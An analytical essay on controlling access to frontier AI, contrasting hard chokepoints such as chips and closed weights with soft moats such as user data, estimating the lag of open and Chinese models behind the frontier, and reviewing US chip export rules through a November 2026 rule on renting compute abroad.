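# Soft Moats and Hard Chokepoints in Controlling Access to Frontier AI

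## What frontier AI capability consists of and how a lead can be protected

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models do many kinds of work, from writing software to answering graduate-level science questions, whereas earlier AI programs each did one job. A few firms, nearly all in the United States and China, build frontier models. A firm or state that is ahead can protect its position by withholding something rivals need, such as advanced chips or the finished model. Writers on economic coercion call a place where someone can cut off access a chokepoint. The leader can also hold advantages that a rival does not acquire by learning how the model works, or even by stealing it, such as a large body of users whose daily use keeps improving the product. Business writers call a company's lasting advantage a moat.

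### What goes into a model

A frontier model is a neural network, which consists of simple calculating units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a strength, expressed as a number called a weight. During training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights wherever the output is wrong. Anyone who has the trained weights and enough chips can run the model.

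The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, states that AI developers need data, specialised labour and computing resources. It estimates that assembling these from scratch for a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Compute is the computing power used to train or run models. Pre-training, the stage that gives a model its broad base of information, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Running the finished model also takes chips, and more of them now that developers build reasoning systems, which work through intermediate steps before they answer.

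Developers first collect the data from across the internet and filter out duplicates and harmful material. In post-training, which refines the model for particular uses, people label examples and rate answers. After release, the developer gets more data by collecting feedback and records from users.

Algorithms are the methods of training, and a better one reaches the same result with less compute. Much of this knowledge can be written down, and firms used to publish it. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) notes that OpenAI described the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 (2019) but disclosed almost nothing about those of GPT-4 (2023). According to the paper, algorithmic improvements now spread mainly when employees change companies. Some skills are tacit knowledge, which documents do not convey. For example, keeping a training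 run efficient across an enormous cluster of chips is a hard engineering problem that people learn to solve largely by working on it.

The ingredients of frontier AI capability move in different ways. A chip can be in only one place at a time, but model weights can be copied in full without removing the original. Engineers take their skills with them when they move, and user data goes to whoever runs the service.

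### How a model reaches its users

The owner of a closed-weight model keeps the weights private and runs the model for users. They send requests through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another. The owner can charge for a request, refuse it, filter the answer or withdraw the model.

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own hardware, "with no usage bill and nobody logging what you ask it", as Times Higher Education put it after the Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of its Kimi K3 in 2026. The developer cannot recall such a model, and its safeguards are easier to remove. *Economic Incentives of Open Source Foundation Models* points out that openness comes in degrees, since a developer may publish the weights but withhold the training data, code or documentation.

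Even when a model's weights are closed, competitors can copy some of its capabilities through distillation, which means training one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, the "teacher". According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a state-of-the-art model. Distillation needs an existing teacher, so it cannot by itself push the frontier forward, but it can help a follower catch up. Distilling a model and taking a chip apart to learn its design are both forms of reverse engineering, which means working out how to reproduce a product from the product itself or its behaviour.

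### Hard chokepoints

A hard chokepoint is a point that anyone seeking access must pass through and whose holder can turn them away. Much of the thinking about such points goes back to *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019), which begins with how networks grow. Newcomers tend to connect to whichever point already has the most connections, and a service that becomes more valuable with every user attracts more users. After some years, a few hubs carry most of the traffic.

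Farrell and Newman's main example is SWIFT, the Society for Worldwide Interbank Financial Telecommunication, a cooperative that carries payment instructions between banks. European and American banks set it up in 1973 to replace slow, insecure telegrams and to avoid depending on a competing system from the bank that later became Citibank. It grew from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. Its founders wanted cheaper transactions and gave no thought to state power, but a government with authority over such a hub gains two kinds of leverage. It can cut others off from the hub or penalise their use of it, which Farrell and Newman call the chokepoint effect. It can also watch what passes through the hub, which they call the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's architectural plan that let one or a few observers see everyone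 else.

*The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor exploits its position in an embedded network to gain a bargaining advantage. Farrell and Newman add that, besides a network of the right shape, the actor needs legal or physical jurisdiction over the hub and institutions capable of using it. In financial messaging, the United States and its allies, acting together, could both monitor the network and cut others off from it. In internet communications, the United States could make the hubs hand over information, but it had no domestic institutions for demanding that they exclude another country.

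*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) applies the idea to frontier AI, where the hub is a handful of products and the cloud infrastructure that serves them. The idea fits closed-weight models well. Their owner sees the requests and can refuse customers, and its government can order it to, as the US government showed in June 2026 when it required licences for foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. The owner can't see or refuse requests when someone else runs the weights on their own machine.

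A chokepoint holds only if there are few suppliers, buyers have no close substitute, and the holder can detect who is seeking access and enforce a refusal. Farrell and Newman exclude ordinary commodities with many sellers from their argument, and they note that when hubs lie in several jurisdictions, the states concerned have to act together. Buyers who fear losing access can also invest in substitutes. Woodward and Rogoyski attribute the investment by Europe, Russia and China in their own satellite navigation systems to the mere possibility that the United States would deny them GPS.

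Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that chips are a weak chokepoint because smugglers evade detection by moving them through third countries, and because more efficient algorithms partly substitute for hardware. It concludes that "any single point of control will be circumvented". Its evidence doesn't support a claim that strong, since it also acknowledges that export controls limit Chinese companies' computing resources. A chokepoint that some chips get past may still raise rivals' costs and delay them, which is valuable to a leader who only needs time.

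### Soft moats

A soft moat is an advantage that persists even when rivals know how the leader's system works or have a copy of it. It needs an input that the leader keeps receiving and that a copy doesn't include. The input may be data, as in a data network effect, where use of the product yields data that improves it and so attracts more use. The input may also be the work of outside developers who build on the leader's system, or the contributions of partners who pool their efforts.

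Switching costs, meaning what a user or developer loses by moving to a rival system, help maintain the supply of the input. Pilz and colleagues point to Google's integration of its chatbot into its search engine and office software, which might keep customers even if a competitor offered a similar model. Farrell and Newman make a similar point about Facebook, which withstood challengers with ostensibly better products because it makes little sense for people to leave if their friends stay.

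This sense of "moat" is narrower than the common one. An internal Google memo leaked in 2023 contained the line "We have no moat, and neither does OpenAI", which Woodward and Rogoyski read as a worry that nothing fundamental prevented one laboratory from overtaking another. A secret or a patent would count as a moat in that looser sense, but not in the sense used here.

*Old Moats for New Models*, by Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, uses two terms from economics that help explain how a lead can be protected. Appropriability is a firm's ability to control the knowledge that its innovations generate. Secrecy is one way to get it, but it works only until someone else learns the secret. Complementary assets are the specialised infrastructure and capabilities that a newcomer needs and to which established firms can ration access. They include both chokepoints and moats. A cloud provider can refuse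 to rent out its chips, whereas a rival can struggle to attract users without anyone refusing it anything. Chokepoints can also depend on secrecy. An API controls access to a closed-weight model only as long as the weights stay secret, because users can get the model without the API if the weights leak.

Unlike a secret, a patent requires the inventor to publish the method in exchange for the right, for a limited period, to sue those who copy it. That right is useful only where courts can reach the copier, so it offers little protection against a foreign intelligence service. Being first gives a firm a head start, which ends when the next firm arrives unless the leader has used the time to gain users or get further ahead.

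### The full-copy test

The full-copy test separates these cases fairly well. The test is to ask what advantage the leader would still have in a year if a rival received all its files today. The one-year period is a convention, but it gives a capable rival enough time to use the files. Three imaginary examples show how the test works.

If a drinks company depends on a secret recipe, a competitor that obtains it could be bottling the same drink well within a year. The company would keep only the advantages that never came from the secret, such as its brand.

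Suppose a telephone company gave a rival all its wiring diagrams and switching software. The rival could build an equally good exchange, but its customers would have almost nobody to call, so subscribers would stay with the original company. That company would keep nearly all of its advantage unless a regulator forced the two networks to connect.

If a thief stole all the drawings and manuals from a uranium enrichment plant, which concentrates the isotope that reactors and bombs use, the thief would probably still be looking a year later for special materials, precision parts, and people experienced in running the machines. The plant's owner would still be ahead, but only because suppliers refuse to sell and skill takes time to acquire. Once the thief had a working plant, the owner would no longer be the only one able to enrich uranium.

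As the enrichment plant shows, an advantage can survive the test without being a soft moat, so it also matters what sustains the advantage. The same question applies to a frontier developer. A rival with copies of its files, including the weights, code and training data, could soon run the same model if it had enough chips. The developer would still have its own chips, its engineers' tacit knowledge, its users and the outside developers who build on its system. Chips remain an advantage for as long as rivals cannot buy or make enough of them, which depends on money and chokepoints. Users and outside developers could form a soft moat if what they supply improves the product or keeps others from leaving.

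The test assumes that a single copy is stolen on one date. Ongoing copying is a harsher test. An informant on the staff can pass on each new model and each month's data, which undercuts an advantage built on data but does not transfer any subscribers.

### A lead and a level

Staying ahead of rivals is a different aim from keeping a given capability from them. The first aim concerns a lead, which is the distance between leader and follower. The second concerns a level, which is a fixed capability that others either have or lack, such as writing working exploits (programs that use a software flaw to break into a system).

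Pilz and colleagues model the performance a developer gets from spending *i* dollars on training compute. Hardware prices determine how many operations the money buys, *H(i)*, and the state of algorithms determines what performance *p* those operations yield, so *p = A(H(i))*. Better chips raise *H* and better methods raise *A*. A given performance therefore costs less each year, which is the access effect, and a given budget buys more performance, which is the performance effect. Pilz and colleagues adapted both effects from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), where the scarce resource is data. The access effect can be large. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test collection, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

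Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leader's capability is 10, the follower's is 6, and each gains 4 points a year. After a year they are at 14 and 10. The lead is still 4 points, but the follower can now do everything the leader could do a year earlier, including producing working exploits if those become possible at 9. The model is conceptual, and its simplest version assumes that everyone shares equally in new methods and that budgets stay constant. Relaxing those assumptions mostly favours the leader, since the largest investors have raised their spending faster than others and keep their best methods to themselves. Published or stolen weights help followers, because they can skip the cost of training.

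A soft moat acts on the leader's side of this comparison by bringing the leader more data, revenue or loyal users. None of these makes it more expensive for anyone else to reach 9. At most, a moat delays a follower indirectly by taking customers whose money and data would have gone into the follower's next model. A moat can also preserve a lead in the market after the lead in performance has gone. Pilz and colleagues expect this where performance nears a ceiling, as it did long ago in handwritten digit recognition, and smaller firms catch up on quality while customers stay with the leader. Keeping others from reaching a given level requires a chokepoint without large gaps, since a single public release of capable weights is enough to give them access.

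When others are not denied access to AI capabilities, the value of a lead depends on how those capabilities are used. In stock trading, a small edge over competitors can bring outsized rewards, even if everyone has last year's software. In computer security, a leader can use its better model to find and repair flaws before others exploit them with weaker models. Pilz and colleagues warn that a lead may offer less protection in biology, because even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker one. Where defence is possible, the lag matters most, meaning the time a follower needs to reach a level the leader has reached, because the repairs have to be finished within that time.

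## How large the lead is and how copying shortens it

Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed-weight models by about four months on average. This estimate comes from *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026), by Edwards and Emberson of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. They used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score. The best closed model led the best open model by an average of 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. That is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, which scores 150, and GPT-5.5, from April 2026, which scores about 158.

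Open-weight models are a convenient stand-in for followers in general because anyone can test them and nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight.

### How the lag depends on the method

For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Edwards and Emberson took the highest-scoring open model so far and found the most recent date on which the world's best model was not significantly better than it. Because the scores are estimates, they recalculated them many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. They counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. The lag was four months under this generous rule, and six months when they required the open model's estimated score to be higher.

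The stricter figure fits the 8-point gap better. Epoch AI finds that the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, which is less than 5 points in four months but 7 points in six. Uneven release dates add some noise. A follower's score usually falls between those of two leading models, so comparing it with the better one understates the lag and comparing it with the weaker one overstates it, as scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* scaling01 prefers to fit smooth lines through the leaders' and followers' scores and measure the distance between them.

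The choice of tests can matter even more. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, put the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of about two months. CAISI used item response theory, a method from educational testing, treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has a capability *θᵢ*, each task *j* has a difficulty *δⱼ*, and the model solves the task with probability *σ(θᵢ − δⱼ)*, where *σ* is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. On CAISI's scale, a 200-point advantage roughly triples the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5 should solve more than nine in ten of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

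Much of the disagreement between CAISI and DeepSeek comes from tests that DeepSeek did not report. On PortBench, a private test of translating programs from one language to another, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public programming test, they scored 74% and 81%. Developers can tune a model to a public test, and the test's answers can end up in the training data. CAISI also chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, which makes its figure more credible than the developer's. *How far behind are open models* concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also cautions that private testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, and poor hosting may make them look worse than they are.

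Estimates of the lag differ even for a single model. Z.ai, a company in Beijing, released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found its overall capability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, and its cyber capability similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and estimated a lag of 3.4 months.

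The gap also varies by skill. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 took first place in a human-preference ranking of code for web pages. K3 solved about 39% of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, while some American models solved close to 90%.

Epoch AI finds that Chinese models lagged American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and December 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The longest lag ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. Over roughly the same period, Epoch AI put the lag of open models at three months. Part of the difference is probably because the comparison between countries treated two scores as tied only if they were within one point. When Kimi K3 appeared in July 2026, Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects that the gap had shrunk to perhaps three to five months, from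 an earlier, debated estimate of six to nine, but he was relying on Moonshot's release materials.

All these estimates compare models that outsiders can test. Leading laboratories sometimes keep their most capable models to themselves, so their real lead is probably longer than the measured one.

### The gap on cyber tasks

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the lag at four to seven months in computer security, where followers' capabilities are a concern in themselves. AISI had found a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

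The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, ranging from problems for a technically trained novice to ones for someone with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best models from four months earlier at every level of difficulty. The higher figure comes from longer attacks on simulated computer networks. One of these, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and about 20 machines, and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on it as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. UK AISI treats this result as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks, and because a model may stall for lack of planning ability rather than hacking skill.

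The gap between open and closed models may not keep narrowing. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps that UK AISI had seen since it began testing in 2023. The open models in its study had caught up only with closed models from before those jumps.

The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested the model on ExploitBench, which contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. A model gets credit for each stage of an attack, from crashing the program to running code of the attacker's choice. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder. They reached the final stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 never reached it.

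On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps, while the most capable American models completed 28.5. Kimi K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and the two strongest closed models UK AISI had tested earlier finished it in six and seven.

The institutes switched off the system-level safeguards of the American models, so the results compare what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. An attacker might therefore get more help from Kimi K3 than from a more capable closed model that refuses. The assessment is also preliminary. Kimi K3's overall cyber rating is based only on ExploitBench and has a wide confidence interval. The simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

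A large gap in scores can correspond to a fairly short lag in time. Earlier in July, CAISI reported ExploitBench scores of 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. If those results are comparable with the later ones, Kimi K3 was not far below GPT-5.5, which was then about three months old. That would mean much of Kimi K3's distance from the frontier came from progress the leaders had made since April. The comparison is rough, since CAISI's earlier report gives GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on the same benchmark.

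### Lead time and secrecy in other industries

A lead of a few months is short by the standards of manufacturing. Edwin Mansfield surveyed 100 American firms for *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985) and reported that rivals generally knew about a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. They generally had detailed information about how the product or process worked within about a year of its development. The information spread through departing employees, suppliers, customers and reverse engineering, among other routes.

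Mansfield measured how long it took rivals to get the information, whereas the AI lags are the time it takes followers to have a working product of similar quality. By these measures, followers in AI often have the product sooner than a manufacturer's rivals used to get the details.

In two large surveys, American research managers reported how firms protect the profits from their innovations. For *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (1987), Levin, Klevorick, Nelson and Winter had 650 managers in 130 lines of business rate the effectiveness of each method from 1 to 7. For *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (2000), Cohen, Nelson and Walsh used a 1994 survey in which 1,478 research laboratories reported the share of their innovations for which each method had been effective. The table gives the averages.

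| Method | Levin: products | Levin: processes | Cohen: products | Cohen: processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time | 5.4 | 5.1 | 53% | 38% |
| Secrecy | 3.6 | 4.3 | 51% | 51% |
| Patents (to prevent copying) | 4.3 | 3.5 | 35% | 23% |
| Sales and service | 5.6 | 4.6 | 43% | 31% |

In both surveys, managers rated lead time well above patents. They ranked secrecy last for products in the earlier survey but rated it almost as highly as lead time in the later one. Sales and service, which a rival does not get by copying a design, also rated higher than patents. However, the managers were giving opinions about commercial rivals, so their answers are weak evidence about theft by a foreign state. They were also judging whether a method protected profits, which it can do even after competitors have the same technology.

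### A model of theft and continued copying

A simple model shows how long a lead survives copying. Suppose that the leader's capability rises by *g* index points a year and the rival's by *r*, and that the rival then steals the leader's weights. If the rival has enough chips to run the model, the gap falls to zero that day. After *t* years the gap is

*(g − r)t*.

The lag, measured in time, is *(1 − r/g)t*, because the leader passed the rival's current level *rt/g* years after the theft.

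If *g* is 15 points a year, close to the 14 that Epoch AI measured, a rival that improves at half the leader's rate falls 7.5 points, or six months, behind in one year. The next table shows other cases, including how long the gap takes to return to 8 points, the recent average between open and closed models.

| Rival's rate (points a year) | Gap after one year | Lag after one year | Time until the gap is 8 points again |
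|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 points | 12 months | 6 months |
| 7.5 | 7.5 points | 6 months | 13 months |
| 12 | 3 points | 2.4 months | 32 months |
| 15 | 0 points | 0 months | never |

A single theft therefore does the most lasting damage when the rival improves nearly as fast as the leader. Epoch AI's estimate of the open-weight lag was three months up to October 2025 and four months afterwards, so followers as a group have almost kept pace, which looks more like the bottom of the table than the top. But their measured progress includes whatever they copied, and *r* is the rate at which a rival improves without further copying. A rival that depends heavily on copying might slow down a lot if the leader cut it off.

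A standing channel, meaning a route through which copying continues, keeps the gap limited. If the rival can always obtain what the leader had *d* years ago, the gap is at most *gd*. With *g* at 15 points a year and a delay of four months, the limit is 15 × 1/3 = 5 points. The gap is smaller if the rival's own work gets it further than copying does. Distillation, which Moonshot allegedly used to train Kimi K3, can serve as such a channel, and so can an informant on the leader's staff. The delay *d* includes the time needed to obtain the material and turn it into a working model, and the limit applies only to skills that can be copied through the channel.

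After a single theft, the leader can rebuild its lead over time if it progresses faster than the rival. If the rival can keep copying through a standing channel with a four-month delay, it is never more than four months behind. Faster progress by the leader then widens the gap in points but not in months. To gain more time, the leader has to close the channel or lengthen the delay.

An ongoing channel for copying would produce a steady lag of three or four months, but so would two developers working independently at the same speed if one started a few months later. The index cannot distinguish between these explanations, so the short lag is not in itself evidence of copying.

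The model assumes that capability lies on one scale, that both sides improve at constant rates, and that the theft does not change those rates. Epoch AI finds that growth in the leading score sped up by 90% in April 2024, so constant rates are at best an approximation over short periods. A thief who also took training code might improve faster, and a leader that lost customers to the thief might have less to spend on research. The model also leaves out users and outside developers.

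If AI speeds up AI research, each side's rate of improvement depends on the models it has, and a thief can also use a stolen model for research. If having that model doubles both sides' rates, to 30 points a year for the leader and 15 for the rival, the gap after a year is 15 points instead of 7.5, but the lag is still six months. If instead the leader's newest models double its own rate and the stolen model doesn't speed up the rival, the gap is 22.5 points and the lag is nine months. With a standing channel and a four-month delay, a leader improving by 30 points a year can be up to 10 points ahead instead of 5. A few months' lead would then matter more in competition, as would the ability to keep the newest models secret.

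### What the same lag means for a dangerous capability

The extra points do not help when the aim is to keep others from reaching a fixed level, such as a capability that is dangerous in itself. Suppose the leader's model can first write working exploits for a widely used browser on 1 January. The model of a rival four months behind can do so on 1 May, whether the leader is by then 5 points ahead or 10. If the rival steals the weights on 1 January, it has the capability that day and keeps it even after the leader rebuilds its lead.

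UK AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare, but they may have less time than the measured lag. If the developer takes two months to give them access, a four-month lag leaves them two months to find flaws, write fixes and get users to install them.

A follower's model can also succeed at a task occasionally before it can do so reliably. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts at "The Last Ones", which suggests a success rate of about 10%, although with so few attempts the true rate could be below 1% or above 40%. At 10%, ten independent attempts would give an attacker a 65% chance of at least one success. Real defenders might notice the failures and respond, which the simulated network did not allow for. If nobody is monitoring the network, an attacker who needs to succeed only once loses little by using the less reliable model.

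## Computing power as a chokepoint

A rival that learns a leader's methods, or steals its weights, still needs chips to use them. Since 2022 the US government has limited which AI chips Chinese companies can buy, and in November 2026 it extended the limits to chips they rent abroad.

### Why compute is easier to control than software

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives four reasons why governments can control compute more easily than data, algorithms or trained models. Outsiders can detect compute, owners can exclude others from it, regulators can measure it, and very few companies make it.

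Large clusters of chips are hard to hide. A server with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 kilowatts, so a cluster of 20,000 chips needs more than 25 megawatts even before cooling. The building may cover several football fields and needs permits and a large power connection. An owner could hide the cluster underground or inside a factory, although nobody had demonstrated this for an AI supercomputer when Sastry and colleagues wrote. A bigger difficulty is that satellite images may show where the chips are, but not who is using them or for what.

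Whoever has a chip can stop others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. Hackers can steal computing time, but only until the owner notices and locks them out. Nobody has that kind of control over a published algorithm. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption method and failed.

Regulators can count chips and compare their specifications, but nobody has a comparable way to measure the skill of a research team. US rules rate chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each value it processes. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800.

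These advantages apply only to large amounts of compute. Sastry and colleagues estimate that running one copy of a trained model might take only a few dozen chips. Inspectors have little chance of finding so few. Controls on compute are therefore more useful against a company that wants to train a frontier model, or serve one to millions of people, than against a thief who wants to run a stolen one.

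### Who can refuse at each step of the supply chain

Chip factories print circuits onto silicon with light, a process called lithography. The most advanced factories use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. ASML can refuse to sell a machine, and the Dutch government can block its export by denying a licence. Some analysts think a factory could make high-end chips with other machines, but much less efficiently.

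TSMC, in Taiwan, makes the large majority of advanced AI chips for the companies that design them. In 2020 it had about 90% of the contract market for chips of the 10-nanometre generation or newer, and Samsung had the rest. A designer that TSMC turns away therefore has few alternatives. Nvidia is the dominant designer. Sastry and colleagues put its share of the market for data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, the kind of chip that most AI developers use) at over 90%. Nvidia can refuse to sell to a customer or a country.

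An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. The main suppliers are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Any of them can refuse an order, though the buyer might then try the other two.

Companies such as Dell and Supermicro build AI chips into servers and sell the servers to data-centre operators, which can use them or rent them out. Outside China, Amazon, Microsoft and Google run most of the data centres that can train large models, and they can refuse to rent to a customer.

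Several of these companies are outside the United States, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, can still restrict many of their sales. Its foreign direct product rule covers goods made abroad by foreign companies, even without American parts, if the design, the design software or the factory's equipment came from US technology. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) widened the rule's reach and put high-bandwidth memory (HBM) under control. According to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*, the new version covers foreign chipmaking machines that contain even one US-made chip, and BIS presumes that all of them do. Allied governments also have their own export controls.

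Refusing to sell works best near the start of the supply chain. ASML sells enormous machines to a handful of factories, so it would be hard to divert one unnoticed. Servers are easier to divert because they are small enough to move by lorry and are sold to many buyers in many countries.

### US chip rules from 2022 to mid-2026

BIS issued its first broad controls on advanced chips for China on 7 October 2022. BIS has said they were meant to restrict China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make its own for military advantage. The original limits depended partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with other chips. In October 2023, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), BIS replaced that test with performance density, roughly a chip's performance for its size, so designers could no longer get under the limit by slowing the connections between chips.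 It also extended licensing to 43 countries to stop resale to China. From then on, companies headquartered in China needed a licence even for chips they meant to install elsewhere.

In January 2025, just before President Biden left office, BIS issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, which set worldwide limits on chip exports and added the first export control on the weights of certain advanced closed models. The framework divided countries into three tiers. According to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, BIS set a quota of 790 million TPP per country, equivalent to about 50,000 high-end chips, which a country could double by reaching an understanding with the US government. American companies and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the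 framework.

Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the best chips, but it appeared that they could rent access to them in someone else's data centre. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of advanced American AI chips as operators built data centres to serve Chinese customers.

Policy on direct sales tightened and then loosened. In April 2025 the government began requiring a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within the 2023 limits, and in August it began granting those licences. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in January, went further by letting officials consider exports to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200 case by case instead of presuming refusal. BIS kept the presumption for re-exports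 from third countries and for Chinese companies abroad.

The January rule, published in the Federal Register, lets an exporter send China and Macau at most half as many units of a chip as it ships to customers for use in the United States. Making the exported chips must not take factory capacity away from American orders, and the buyer must prevent unauthorised remote use of them.

On 31 May 2026, BIS reminded exporters that they still needed a licence to send advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies anywhere in the world. *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, traces this requirement to the 2023 rules. But it was still unclear whether a Malaysian company could legally buy chips and rent them to a Chinese one.

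### The November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad

BIS (2026) announced a rule on remote access on 15 November. Its stated purpose is to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries". The Federal Register posted the text on 16 November and published it on 19 November, when the rule took effect. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

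The central provision requires a licence to send advanced chips or servers to any data centre in the world if the sender knows that doing so will give a restricted company access to more than 12 million TPP. A company is restricted if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch, the threshold equals about 750 H100s. That is less than 4% of a 20,000-chip cluster.

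BIS counts capacity across linked data centres, meaning sites that share resources and workloads. A Chinese company could apparently still rent less capacity at each of several unlinked sites. That would be enough to serve a model to customers but awkward for a large training run, whose chips have to exchange data constantly.

Several provisions target intermediaries. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the rule also covers a data centre's customers if they train or provide models for restricted companies. The supplier must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers. If the data centre won't provide the information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use.

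The rule also applies to chips already abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that an operator needs permission to switch its chips to serving a restricted company above the threshold, even if it had no part in the original export. Data centres that already served such companies must get a licence within 90 days of 19 November, by mid-February 2027, or face future export restrictions.

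BIS will review applications case by case. It made an exception for computing power that a company uses only for commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people in online shops and on social media. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that companies must file with BIS to use the exception. The exception could be hard to police because Alibaba and ByteDance, which owns TikTok, run large commercial services and also build advanced models.

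A BIS rule now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees an elevated risk of diversion. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments every month. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the rule also restores a licence requirement for other countries, including the United Arab Emirates. Chip factories and the companies that package and test chips face tighter limits on work for unapproved designers. These limits build on the customer checks in BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). BIS also formally repealed the diffusion framework, including its control on model weights.

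The legal basis is open to challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS used to advise companies that providing computing capacity was not subject to export rules, because the provider doesn't ship anything to the user. BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed new powers. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 (Li, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, 2026). BIS now says its 2023 rule already prohibited this kind of rental, which would make many past contracts violations.

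Another gap is that Chinese companies can legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis published after the rule took effect.

### How much compute gets through

Chinese companies have obtained American computing power by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and buying them under licence. A Wall Street Journal article in Mint reports estimates for smuggling and rental that the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, published in October 2026. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* reports a rental estimate from Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm. The table lists these estimates alongside figures from SemiAnalysis, American prosecutors and the press.

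| Route | Figure | Source | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental abroad | 24% of China's AI compute | IFP | Estimate |
| Rental abroad | Roughly 30% of AI compute available to Chinese firms | Hutong Research | Estimate |
| Smuggling | 22% of China's AI compute in 2026 | IFP | Estimate |
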